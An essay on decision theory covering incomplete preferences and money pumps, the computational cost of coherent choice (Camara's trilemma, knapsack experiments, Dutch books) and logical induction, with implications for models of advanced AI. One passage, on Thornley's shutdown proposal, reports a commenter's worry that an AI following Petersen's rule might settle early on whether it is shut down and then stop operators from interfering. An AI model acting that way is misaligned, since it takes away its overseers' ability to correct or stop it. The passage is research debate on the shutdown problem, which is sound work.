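### Gains from completing preferences

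The AI researcher John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences, using the example of an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that he had been mistaken. They claim that such an agent can make its preferences more complete through a contract, an advance commitment or self-modification, and that it will then do strictly better even by its original preferences.

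Suppose a shopper judges a basket of fruit by sweetness and freshness, and refuses any trade that makes it worse in either respect. A grocer offers her two trades. One makes the basket 3 points sweeter and 1 point less fresh, and the other makes it 3 points fresher and 1 point less sweet. She refuses both, although together they would have improved the basket by 2 points in each respect. We can think of her as a committee of two subagents, one for sweetness and one for freshness, each with a veto. Both would gain if each agreed to allow the other's trade. If they routinely made such deals, the shopper would act as though she had a fixed exchange rate between sweetness and freshness, and so a single utility function.

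In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only this one decision rule, which he calls a myopic veto. He agrees that the rule leads to dominated strategies. For example, if the woman with the egg followed the rule, she would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if she knew that the dealer would then offer to take the album back in exchange for the egg and a dollar.

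But an agent with gaps doesn't have to use the veto rule. If the shopper considers both trades together, she can rule out refusing both, because that is worse in every respect than accepting both. She can still accept both or either one alone, and none of these options is worse than another in both respects. So she can avoid the loss without adopting an exchange rate. An exchange rate would be more useful if the trades came as a surprise, because she could apply it to each one without knowing about the rest. The gain still wouldn't determine which rate she should adopt, since she would accept both trades at any rate that makes a point of sweetness worth between a third of a point and 3 points of freshness.

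Wentworth later published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which assumes that the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. It covers only how the agent values the state of the world at a final time, which leaves out goals like the musician's wish to play a whole song.

### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops the idea of comparing whole plans. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Thornley's policy, read literally, isn't enough to make an agent invulnerable, because it concerns only options that the agent has already turned down. It wouldn't stop the woman from keeping her egg and missing the extra dollar.

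Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow when it chooses, and picks any that was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. The woman would never plan to keep the egg if another plan led to the egg and a dollar, and she would never plan to give up the egg and the dollar and end up with only the egg. Otherwise she could choose as she liked.

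The proofs assume strong acyclicity rather than full transitivity. Strong acyclicity means that no chain of weak preferences with at least one strict step leads back to its starting point. Petersen shows that, under this assumption, an agent that follows the rule is invulnerable when it knows every choice it will face. The result also holds when chance plays a part, if either the agent uses backward induction or the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

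An agent might still lose its gaps by following such a rule. After the woman has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses the egg alone, as if she preferred the album. If every choice restricts her later choices in this way, she might eventually act as though her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen to an agent that knows what choices are coming, and gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its original choice was arbitrary.

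If new options can appear unexpectedly, some trammelling does occur, but Petersen proves a limit on it. He sorts the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. Roughly, these are the best option from each class.

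Ordinary gaps don't fit this result very well, because it assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. Suppose the woman would take the egg and a million dollars over the album. She can compare that bundle with both the album and the egg alone, so the assumption implies that she can compare the egg with the album, which she can't. The guarantee therefore covers only gaps that no bonus would close.

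A commenter objected that Petersen's rule only moves all the trammelling to the start, since the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters for Thornley's proposal in *The shutdown problem* to train AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but don't resist being shut down. The commenter worried that a system following the rule might decide at the start whether its shutdown button would be pressed, and then stop its operators from interfering with that choice. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans the agent was free to choose at the start. The objection suggests that someone who observes the agent later may find it hard to distinguish from one whose preferences were always complete, but it doesn't show that the agent can be exploited.

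### Rational requirements and predictions

Gustafsson could accept most of this and still think that gaps are irrational. He assumes that only what can still happen bears on a rational choice. So when the woman chooses between the album and the egg alone, it doesn't matter that she once turned down the egg and the dollar. Because she has no preference between the remaining options, she can rationally take either. She can therefore end up with a dollar less than she could have had without choosing irrationally at any step, and someone who finds that absurd can conclude that the gaps are at fault.

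Thornley's policy is compatible with Gustafsson's assumption because it selects one of the options that the assumption permits, much as a coin toss would. But if the assumption is true, her preferences don't require her to follow the policy, and another woman with the same preferences could lose the dollar and be just as rational. Some people reject the assumption. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an unsigned blog post, argues that an agent does better in some decision problems by taking into account branches it can no longer reach.

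Whether the policy is rationally required matters less for predicting what machines will do. If an engineer builds the policy into a machine, or training rewards machines that follow it, the machine will keep its dollar. Bales (2023) also addresses prediction in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, and thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way the argument from exploitation fails.

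Simplicity may also push agents towards complete preferences, apart from any threat of exploitation. One commenter argued that anyone who can build an agent with incomplete preferences and a rule like Petersen's could just as easily build an equally powerful agent with complete preferences, which wouldn't need the rule. This seems plausible for an agent that someone writes from scratch, but it is less clear that training would produce the simpler design.

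*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, an essay from May 2026, gives a different reason not to infer dangerous behaviour from expected utility theory. It argues that agents that care about their own actions, and not only about the results, could in theory be as competitive as any others. Counting past actions as part of an outcome also makes it harder to distinguish complete from incomplete preferences. If "the album, after turning down the egg and a dollar" is a different outcome from "the album", some utility function will fit the woman's behaviour. Her preferences have a gap only if we describe the outcomes more coarsely, as the objects she ends up with.

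### The other axioms without completeness

If we give up completeness, money pumps support only part of transitivity. They still count against cycles of strict preference, because the dean's scheme for charging the scholar in advance uses only her strict preferences among the three contracts and would work even if she couldn't compare other things. Thornley's policy wouldn't save her, because his proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Money pumps also count against some cycles that include indifference, if a small bonus is enough to break the tie. But an agent that prefers A to B and B to C and has a gap between A and C can avoid a loss if it knows what is coming.

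The money-pump argument for independence also holds only in part. The woman with the $1 million and $3 million lotteries had a strict preference at every step of the dealer's scheme, so she would still pay him. But if mixing in a chance of nothing had left her with a gap instead of reversing her preference, she would still violate independence, and the scheme wouldn't force her to pay.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss another argument about how an agent with gaps should treat risk, based on cases called opaque sweetening. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes will hold the egg and which the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. Francis and Gustafsson argue that rationality requires the woman to prefer the left box, because it gives her the same chances as the right one, with an extra dollar either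 way. One could object that she may rationally have no preference between the boxes, because she has none between their actual contents, whether the dollar is with the egg or with the album. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, she has to take the free dollar here, but she can keep her gap between the egg and the album.

Continuity never had a true money pump behind it, so the case for it is weakened the least. An agent can therefore have gaps in its preferences and strict priorities, avoid every forced loss, and still have no utility function. If its preferences are strongly acyclic, the gaps can always be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking, usually in more than one way. The threat of money pumps gives the agent no reason to pick one of these rankings, which limits how far that threat alone could push it towards a single well-formed goal.

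## Why coherent choice takes so much computation

An agent with gaps in its preferences could fill them using almost no computation if it didn't care how. For example, it could prefer whichever lottery has the higher average prize weight. Its preferences would then satisfy all four VNM axioms, with weight as the utility function. Indifference between all options takes even less computation and also satisfies the axioms, since a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number represents it.

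Coherent choice takes a lot of computation when an agent's preferences also have to serve a goal that depends on many things at once. A shopper who wants a week of good meals has to consider how the ingredients go together. She could choose consistently by always buying whatever weighs most, but that rule wouldn't give her good meals.

### Short lists and long ones

Coherent preferences rarely arise by chance when there are many options. If a coin toss decides an agent's preference between each pair of three options, the three tosses can come out eight ways, two of which produce a cycle. With 10 options there are 45 pairs, and 2^45 (about 35 trillion) ways to set the preferences. Only 10! of these (3,628,800), one for each possible ranking, contain no cycle, which is about one in ten million. Real agents don't get their preferences from coin tosses, though, and an agent that gives each option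 a fixed score avoids cycles automatically, even if the scores are foolish.

Checking a written list of preferences for cycles is also quick. If an agent has a strict preference between every two of 10 options, we can count how many of the others each option beats. There is no cycle exactly when the 10 counts are all different. The number of pairs to check grows only with the square of the number of options.

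But the number of options grows quickly. A shopper who can take or leave each of 10 goods has 1,024 possible bundles. Bossaerts and colleagues write that she might need 102,247,563 comparisons to have complete preferences over them, but that is the number of ways to rank 10 things with ties allowed. The bundles form only 523,776 pairs. If her preferences are transitive, she can rank all the bundles with fewer than 10,000 comparisons, and find her favourite with 1,023. Their general worry is still reasonable, since a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. Even 50 yes-or-no decisions allow about 10^15 plans. With 100 decisions, a computer that examined a billion plans a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

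### Camara's model

With some goals, an agent can find the best plan without examining every plan. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), by the economist Modibo Camara, identifies these goals. The paper won an award at a computing conference in 2022, and Camara's website lists it as a working paper under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

In the model, an agent faces n separate decisions and chooses one of a few lotteries in each. The outcome is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the income from n assets. One random event can affect many of the lotteries, as a recession affects many shares. A menu of 50 decisions with two options each fits on a few pages but contains 2^50 combinations of choices.

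Camara treats an agent as a rule for choosing from every possible menu. The rule is rational if it always picks a combination with the highest expected utility under some continuous utility function. It is tractable if a computer, given the menu's description, could follow it in polynomial time. Tractability is a condition on the whole rule, because an agent could always memorise the best choice from one particular menu.

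Choosing from a menu of two or three combinations is easy if the agent's utility function is quick to compute and the menu describes the lotteries plainly. The agent computes the expected utility of each combination and picks the one with the highest. In Camara's example of a menu that isn't plain, a holding company tells an investor only that its profits will be high if a delivery route of a certain length exists. She would have to solve a notoriously hard routing problem to know what the company is offering her.

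When the plans are described plainly, an agent can have consistent preferences between any two it is shown, but it may still be unable to find the best of 2^50 plans.

### The risk-averse investor

Camara's results depend on NP-hard problems. A fast method for any one of these would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method despite decades of effort. The conjecture that none exists is called P ≠ NP, and 88% of the theoretical computer scientists who answered a 2018 poll believed it.

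The first theorem concerns an agent that treats the n numbers as interchangeable, like an investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is a sum of separate parts:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

This is a severe restriction. Suppose the investor cares only about her total income and dislikes risk. An extra dollar from one asset is then worth less to her when the others have paid well, so her utility function isn't a sum of this kind. The theorem implies that she can't always maximise it in a reasonable time. Among investors who care only about total income, only risk-neutral ones can always do so.

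A simpler puzzle than the ones in Camara's proof shows where the difficulty comes from. A host wants to divide his guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. This problem is NP-hard. Now suppose an investor has to buy either a red bond or a blue bond for each guest. Someone will then draw one of the feuds at random and toss a coin. On heads, only the red bonds for the two feuding guests will pay, at $1 each. On tails, only their blue bonds will pay, also at $1 each.

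She will get either $2 or nothing if she has bought the same colour for both guests, and $1 for certain if she has bought different colours. A risk-averse investor prefers the certain dollar, so her best portfolio gives different colours to as many feuding pairs as possible. If she could always find that portfolio quickly, the host could use it to split the guests between two rooms, with red in one and blue in the other. A risk-neutral investor gets $1 on average from each pair whatever she buys, so she doesn't need to search for the best portfolio.

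An investor who likes risk could simply buy red bonds for everyone, so her case needs another puzzle. Suppose each guest makes two requests about the dinner, such as fish or no music, and is content if the host grants at least one. It is NP-hard to find the plan that pleases the most guests. Camara shows how to turn this into a menu for an investor whose utility is the square of her total income. She makes each of the host's yes-or-no decisions, and for each guest there are three equally likely events:

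- In the first event, each granted request pays about 82 cents (√⅔ of a dollar).
- In the second, she gets $1 if she refused the guest's first request and $1 if she granted the second.
- In the third, she gets $1 if she granted the first request and $1 if she refused the second.

If she grants both requests, she gets $1.63 in the first event and $1 in each of the others. If she grants only one, she gets 82 cents in the first event, $2 in one of the others and nothing in the third. The average of the squares is 14/9 in both cases. If she grants neither, she gets nothing, $1 and $1, and the average is 6/9. She therefore has to please as many guests as possible to maximise her expected utility. Camara constructs suitable payoffs for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

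### Goals that split into parts

If the utility function is a sum, the agent can make each decision separately. With 50 decisions of two options each, it has to evaluate 100 lotteries instead of about 10^15 combinations. The same property saves memory. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot that cares about 20 yes-or-no features of the world. It would normally have to store 2^20 (about a million) utilities, but if the features contribute separately to its utility, it needs only 40 numbers.

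Narrow choice bracketing means making each decision without regard to the others. Experiments have found people doing this, and economists usually regard it as a mistake. In Camara's model, a tractable agent with interchangeable incomes can obey the axioms only if it chooses as if it were bracketing narrowly.

If a goal's parts aren't interchangeable, they can interact a little without making the best choice hard to compute. Suppose a woman is choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago, and also whether to buy each of 49 products, such as petrol and snow boots. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. For each city, she can decide on each product separately, which takes 196 evaluations in total, and then compare the two cities.

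Camara's general condition, Hadwiger separability, limits how decisions can depend on each other. It uses a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of one decision depends on what the agent chooses in the other. Dots can be deleted, and dots that share a line can be merged. The condition requires that the largest group of mutually linked dots this can produce grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the example of the two cities, every line runs to the choice of city, so the largest such group has two dots. If the decisions are interchangeable, either no two dots share a line or all of them do. Linking them all breaks the condition, so only sums are tractable in that case.

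The theorem that rational and tractable agents must meet this condition relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Camara also proves a partial converse. An agent whose utility function meets the condition can find the best combination in polynomial time if the function is quick to compute and the agent can prepare once it knows how long the menu will be.

### Obeying the axioms or doing well

An agent whose real goal doesn't meet the condition could still obey the axioms by acting on a simpler utility function, but Camara shows that this can be disastrous. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income, so it is moderately risk-averse. For each of 100 assets, it can buy a "spread" or a "bunched" version. One of 102 equally likely events will occur. The spread version of asset 1 pays $1 only in event 1, that of asset 2 pays $1 only in event 2, and so on.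 Every bunched version pays $1 in both event 101 and event 102.

An agent that considers each asset separately will always buy the bunched version, because it is twice as likely to pay. The agent then gets $100 in two events out of 102 and nothing in the rest, so the expected square root of its payoff is 20/102, or about 0.2. If it had bought only spread versions, it would have received $1 in 100 of the 102 events, for an expected square root of about 0.98. By its own standard, it gets about a fifth of what it could have had. With 10,000 assets, that share would fall to about 2%.

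Every rational and tractable rule has this weakness. Because its utility function must be Hadwiger separable, there is always a large group of decisions that have no lines between them, and Camara can build a bad menu from that group. For many goals, including this one, no rule that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff as the number of decisions grows. (This result relies on a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.)

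A simple rule that breaks the axioms does much better. The agent goes through the assets in order and picks the version of each that adds most to its goal, given what it has already bought and assuming all later assets will pay nothing. In the example, it buys the bunched version of asset 1. A second bunched asset would pay in the same two events as the first, so it would add only 0.83/102 to the expected square root, while a spread one would add 1/102. The agent buys spread versions from then on and ends up with 101/102, the best possible result on this menu. On any menu, this "greedy" rule guarantees at least half of the best payoff, provided more income is never worse and has diminishing returns.

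Camara calls this a trilemma. For many goals, no rule can be both rational and tractable and also guarantee a fixed share of the best payoff, though a rule can have any two of these properties.

The greedy rule makes the same choices as an agent with strict priorities, which first considers the value of asset 1 alone, then breaks ties using assets 1 and 2 together, and so on. Such an agent violates only continuity, and no money pump supports that axiom. The trilemma therefore doesn't show that a fast agent that does well by its own goal must be exploitable. Camara addresses a different worry, that the result would disappear if we dropped continuity, by pointing to better rules that break other conditions. One runs both the greedy rule and a rule that obeys the axioms, then takes whichever result is better. Another chooses randomly and guarantees about 63% of the best payoff for an agent that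 cares only about its single largest income.

An agent could also use the greedy rule only on long menus, and compare any two plans directly by the expected square root of income. Its preferences between pairs would then satisfy the axioms. It would still fail Camara's test of rationality, because it would sometimes choose a plan from a long menu when it preferred another one on that menu. This seems more like failing to think of the better plan than like having incoherent preferences. A dealer who found the better plan could charge the agent for pointing it out, but the agent would get a better plan for its money.

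### Worst cases and "as if"

Computer scientists usually judge a method by its slowest case, which an agent may never meet. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible person might give it a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this could be a good way to choose, but says it doesn't count as rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. Objecting to the focus on the slowest case is therefore objecting to that definition. That seems right, and it means an agent could come very close to coherent choice in practice even if perfect coherence is out of reach.

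The theorems also cover only how the work grows as the number of decisions increases, so we can't use them to determine whether an agent with a large computer could choose perfectly among, say, 40 assets. They don't apply to every kind of choice, either. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved in 2011 that if some utility function fits a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then a tractable one does too. Camara gets a different result by studying risky choices and requiring a rule that covers all menus, including those nobody has faced yet.

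The defence that people need only choose as if they maximised expected utility is more plausible than it sounds. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, calculating takes time and effort, so an agent that stopped to calculate would often do worse than one that just acted. Someone who has decided to go to the shop for soap will usually do best to keep walking without reconsidering. An agent's values can also make its decisions easier. If it cares enough about obeying orders, it maximises expected utility by doing what it is told.

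The obedient agent, like the one that ranks prizes by weight, is coherent because its goal is easy to pursue. Habits and plans help with harder goals only if they lead to the right choices. If someone's habits always did so, the reply that Bossaerts and colleagues make to the "as if" defence would apply to her too, because she would have solved an intractable problem. Camara's proofs show that we could offer her a menu of red and blue bonds for each new guest list and seat the guests by her answers. This also meets the objection that people are not computers, because the argument requires only that people cannot quickly solve problems of this kind.

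Another defence is that people come close to maximising expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that, for many problems, finding a nearly optimal solution is as hard as finding an optimal one. That is true of some goals but not others, as the greedy rule's guarantee shows.

### People packing knapsacks

Experiments suggest that computational limits affect people even when there are only about ten items. In the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that doesn't exceed a weight limit. One example from Bossaerts and colleagues has ten items and a limit of 265. If you pack items in order of value per unit of weight until no more fit, the set is worth 322. The best set contains only three items, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375.

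Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave people packing problems with 10 to 12 items and up to five minutes for each. A program did the adding up, and people earned more the closer they came to the best value. The researchers measured difficulty by how many items someone has to choose correctly before packing the rest by value per unit of weight will complete the best set. When that number was 0, about 77% of participants found the best set. When it was 4, about 7% did. Participants put more effort into the harder problems, but not enough to do as well on them. Those who found the best set apparently didn't realise that they had.

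*Not so smart?* reports an experiment on "smart" drugs in which participants solved 50.3% of knapsack problems correctly and again did worse on the harder ones. A measure of difficulty based on one packing method might reflect the way people happen to pack knapsacks. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) used measures that aren't tied to a particular task, and these predicted both time and accuracy in three different tasks. Bossaerts (2026), reviewing two decades of research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, concludes that people faced with hard problems neither treat the resulting uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it.

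These experiments show that people often fail to find the best option, but not that their preferences are inconsistent, since anyone who had packed a knapsack worth 322 would presumably swap it for one worth 375. Bossaerts and colleagues go further and call the completeness axiom implausible, because nobody could rank all the options in a complex decision. This follows if having a preference means having already worked it out, but not if preferences are dispositions, as Gustafsson holds.

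### Keeping probabilities consistent

Camara's agents know the probabilities of all the events. An agent that has to supply its own probabilities must also keep them consistent. If it doesn't, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets, called a "Dutch book", that is sure to lose money. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost him $1.20 and pay $1 whatever the weather.

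His mistake is easy to spot because it involves only two claims, but it can be very hard to find an inconsistency among many connected ones. Suppose he will pay 99.5 cents for a $1 ticket on each of 100 claims about who will come to a party. Each claim has a form like "Ann will come, or Bob will come, or Carol won't". If the claims can't all be true, at least one ticket will be worthless, so a bookmaker who sells him all 100 will take in $99.50 and pay out at most $99. But if the claims can all be true, he might win every bet, so no selection of tickets guarantees the bookmaker a profit.

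To know whether he can make a Dutch book, the bookmaker therefore has to work out whether all the claims can be true together. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, and it is NP-hard. A modern computer could probably handle 100 claims, but no known method is fast on every long list. (With a longer list, the man's price has to be closer to $1 for the example to work.) This difficulty gives the man some protection, because an inconsistency he can't find may be just as hard for the bookmaker to find, unless the bookmaker wrote the list and built a contradiction into it.

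Updating probabilities on evidence can be equally hard. Bossaerts and colleagues cite proofs that computing probabilities is NP-hard in general, even if an approximate answer will do. The party example shows why exact answers are hard. If each guest tosses a fair coin to decide whether to come, the probability that all 100 claims are true is above zero exactly when they can all be true. So even telling whether the probability is zero requires solving the same problem.

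As with utilities, the work shrinks if the parts are fairly independent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an open window and people on the street, both signs of warm weather. Once you know whether it is warm, you learn nothing more about the people from the window. With ten such signs, an agent could store 21 probabilities instead of 2,047. Researchers in artificial intelligence rely heavily on simplifications like this, but some of these simplifications are false of the agent's world, and the agent will then draw wrong conclusions.

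More evidence doesn't always help an agent that is uncertain only because it hasn't done enough computing. In a knapsack problem, for example, the agent already knows every item's value and weight. Bossaerts and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly packed a ten-item knapsack at random and adjusted its beliefs about which items belonged in the best set. After 30 attempts, its beliefs still hadn't settled. There were only 82 ways to fill the knapsack, so the agent would have done better to list them all.

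### Looking ahead

An agent that avoids money pumps by foresight may also have a lot to compute. If it expects k offers and can accept or refuse each, there are up to 2^k paths to consider, which is more than a million for 20 offers. It can often consider far fewer, because many paths lead to the same situation. Suppose the scholar with three possible contracts knows that the dean's later offers depend only on which contract she holds at the time. With 20 offers, she then has at most 60 situations to consider, three for each offer. This shortcut doesn't work if the offers depend on everything she has done before.

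For some agents that don't maximise expected utility, working backwards from the last choice can lead to a bad plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) proposes methods for such agents, in which the agent's successive selves cooperate on a single plan. According to Jaffray, these methods are tractable and prevent both money pumps and other dominated strategies. If so, an agent can protect itself from exploitation without doing all the computation that maximising expected utility requires.

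Even measuring how exploitable someone is can be intractable. Economists have devised a money pump index, which estimates how much money a trader could have extracted from each cycle in a consumer's recorded purchases. There may be an enormous number of cycles, and in 2013 Bart Smeulders and colleagues proved that computing the average over all of them is NP-hard. But they also showed that the largest value is quick to compute, and a trader needs to find only one good cycle to exploit the consumer.

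## Logical induction as a model of limited reasoners

Taylor claims that weak agents are far from coherent. She anticipates the objection that even a weak agent could have coherent probabilities if it were uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. For example, the man who bets on 100 claims about a party can't tell whether they can all be true together, but he could assign a probability to that, as he would to rain. Taylor answers the objection with a theory of mathematical uncertainty that she helped to develop.

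### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In standard logic, a mathematical truth follows from any premise, so if the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain about the digit. If the claim is false, she must be certain that it is false. Either way, she can't give it a probability of 10%, even though that seems sensible if she hasn't done the calculation.

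The standard theory applies only to reasoners who are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can set up a Dutch book against any other reasoner by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

If we repair this by enforcing the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B, she still has no guidance on which probabilities to use before then, when she most needs them.

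### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices and must buy or sell shares at them.

A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. On day n, for example, it might output every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

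We value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has published and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the reasoner if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed limit, while the highest grows without bound as the days pass. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

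Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover takes 100 days to prove it. A trader that buys one share a day risks about $50 before the proof appears. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and the reasoner fails the logical induction criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the prover will never settle. Suppose it proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one. A trader that paid $5 for 10 shares in the first at 20 cents and 10 in the second at 30 cents now has holdings worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays out only when a proof appears. Traders there would be betting on whether a sentence is provable, so if neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, shares in both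 would be worthless, although one of the two must be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm admits one more trader to the market from a list of all efficient traders. It gives each trader a budget and combines their orders into those of one large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, so no trader on the list can make unbounded gains at limited risk.

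Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

### The price of a digit

Suppose the reasoner is pricing the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, and the prover won't be able to compute the digit for years. No trader can make an unlimited profit from a single claim that it can buy only a few times, so the criterion doesn't directly fix this price, but it does restrict the prices of a long series of such claims. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 6 cents, a trader could buy one share in each. It would pay $6 for every hundred shares, and about ten of them would be worth $1 each. The trader could keep its risk bounded by limiting how much it had at stake at any time. If the price stayed at 14 cents, it could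 profit by selling instead. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, the prices approach 10 cents as the series continues.

Now suppose somebody proves only that the digit is odd. Five possibilities remain, so a sensible price for "it is a 7" would be about 20 cents. If the prover later computes the digit and gets a 3, the price has to fall towards zero, because otherwise a trader could keep selling worthless shares. The reasoner's probability has gone from 10% to 20% to about 0%, although it has observed nothing new about the physical world.

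In slides about the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example with the tenth digit of the square root of 10. The probability that it is a 7 is 10% after a minute of thought, 1% after a day and 0% with unlimited time.

### In the limit and on any given day

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices satisfy the ordinary rules of probability. Theorems converge to $1, and sentences that the prover's axioms refute converge to $0. Undecidable sentences, which the axioms can neither prove nor refute, converge to prices strictly between $0 and $1.

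Inductors also learn some patterns before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The prover can check each input only by running the program, which takes longer as the inputs grow. An inductor's price on day n for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. The sum of its prices for the three separate outputs also approaches $1, so these prices can be consistent before the inductor has worked out which output is correct.

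The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. A trader that bought a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" that day would make a million dollars, but the criterion forbids only unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that on day 17 an inductor might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent, if it hadn't yet learned how "and" works for those sentences.

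No one can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become reliable. Suppose we had a formula that gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was within each margin after the given day. An unprovable sentence would eventually fail this check, because its price settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory that includes arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

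The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the theory's developers worked, called it "computable (though inefficient)" in its announcement, *New paper* (2016). The algorithm finds prices by trying one list of prices after another. If the traders placed orders on 50 sentences and prices were in whole cents, there would be about 10^100 possible lists. For each list, the algorithm checks the traders' possible gains under up to 2^50 combinations of true and false. Whole cents would also soon be too imprecise, because the permitted gain halves every day.

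Logical induction gives only limited support to the objection that weak agents can be coherent. It shows that a reasoner without logical omniscience can have useful probabilities, and that efficient traders can't exploit it without limit. But its probabilities may be inconsistent on any given day, and the algorithm needs far more computing power than any weak agent has. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a condition on how probabilities develop over time, which isn't enough for an agent that has to act today.

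### Neither fixed nor shared

Taylor uses logical induction to argue against both diagonality and strong orthogonality. Her argument against diagonality starts with undecidable sentences, which exist in any consistent theory that has enough arithmetic and a computable list of axioms. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine where between $0 and $1 the price of such a sentence settles. Two inductors that give different weights to the same traders could settle on different prices, and no proof could show either to be wrong. More reasoning therefore doesn't lead all inductors to the same beliefs.

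These prices still change as the inductor reasons. Suppose it prices one undecidable sentence, A, at 60 cents and another, B, at 40 cents. The prover then shows that A implies B. A trader can sell a share in A and buy one in B, gaining 20 cents. It can't lose this money later, because B is true whenever A is. If the gap stayed open, the trader could repeat this every day, so the inductor eventually has to close it by lowering the price of A, raising the price of B, or both.

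Taylor concludes that prices like these are neither a fixed component, like the values in the orthogonality thesis, nor one that all good reasoners come to share. She adds that it's hard to know in advance which sentences are undecidable. A price that looks like a free choice may belong to a sentence that the prover will settle in a thousand years, so an engineer can't easily separate the free prices from the rest at the start. Because of the duality between beliefs and values, she expects an advanced agent's values to be just as hard to separate from its beliefs.

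A defender of orthogonality could reply that something in the model does stay fixed. Given the axioms, the prover, and the order and weights of the traders, the algorithm is deterministic, so its final prices are determined from the first day. On this view, today's prices are estimates of the final ones. A theorem in *Logical Induction* fits this reading. For any series of sentences that a program can list efficiently, an inductor's current prices come to match the prices it expects to have later. If it expected a price to rise, the price would already have risen. If values worked like this, an agent might see reflection as discovering what it had always wanted.

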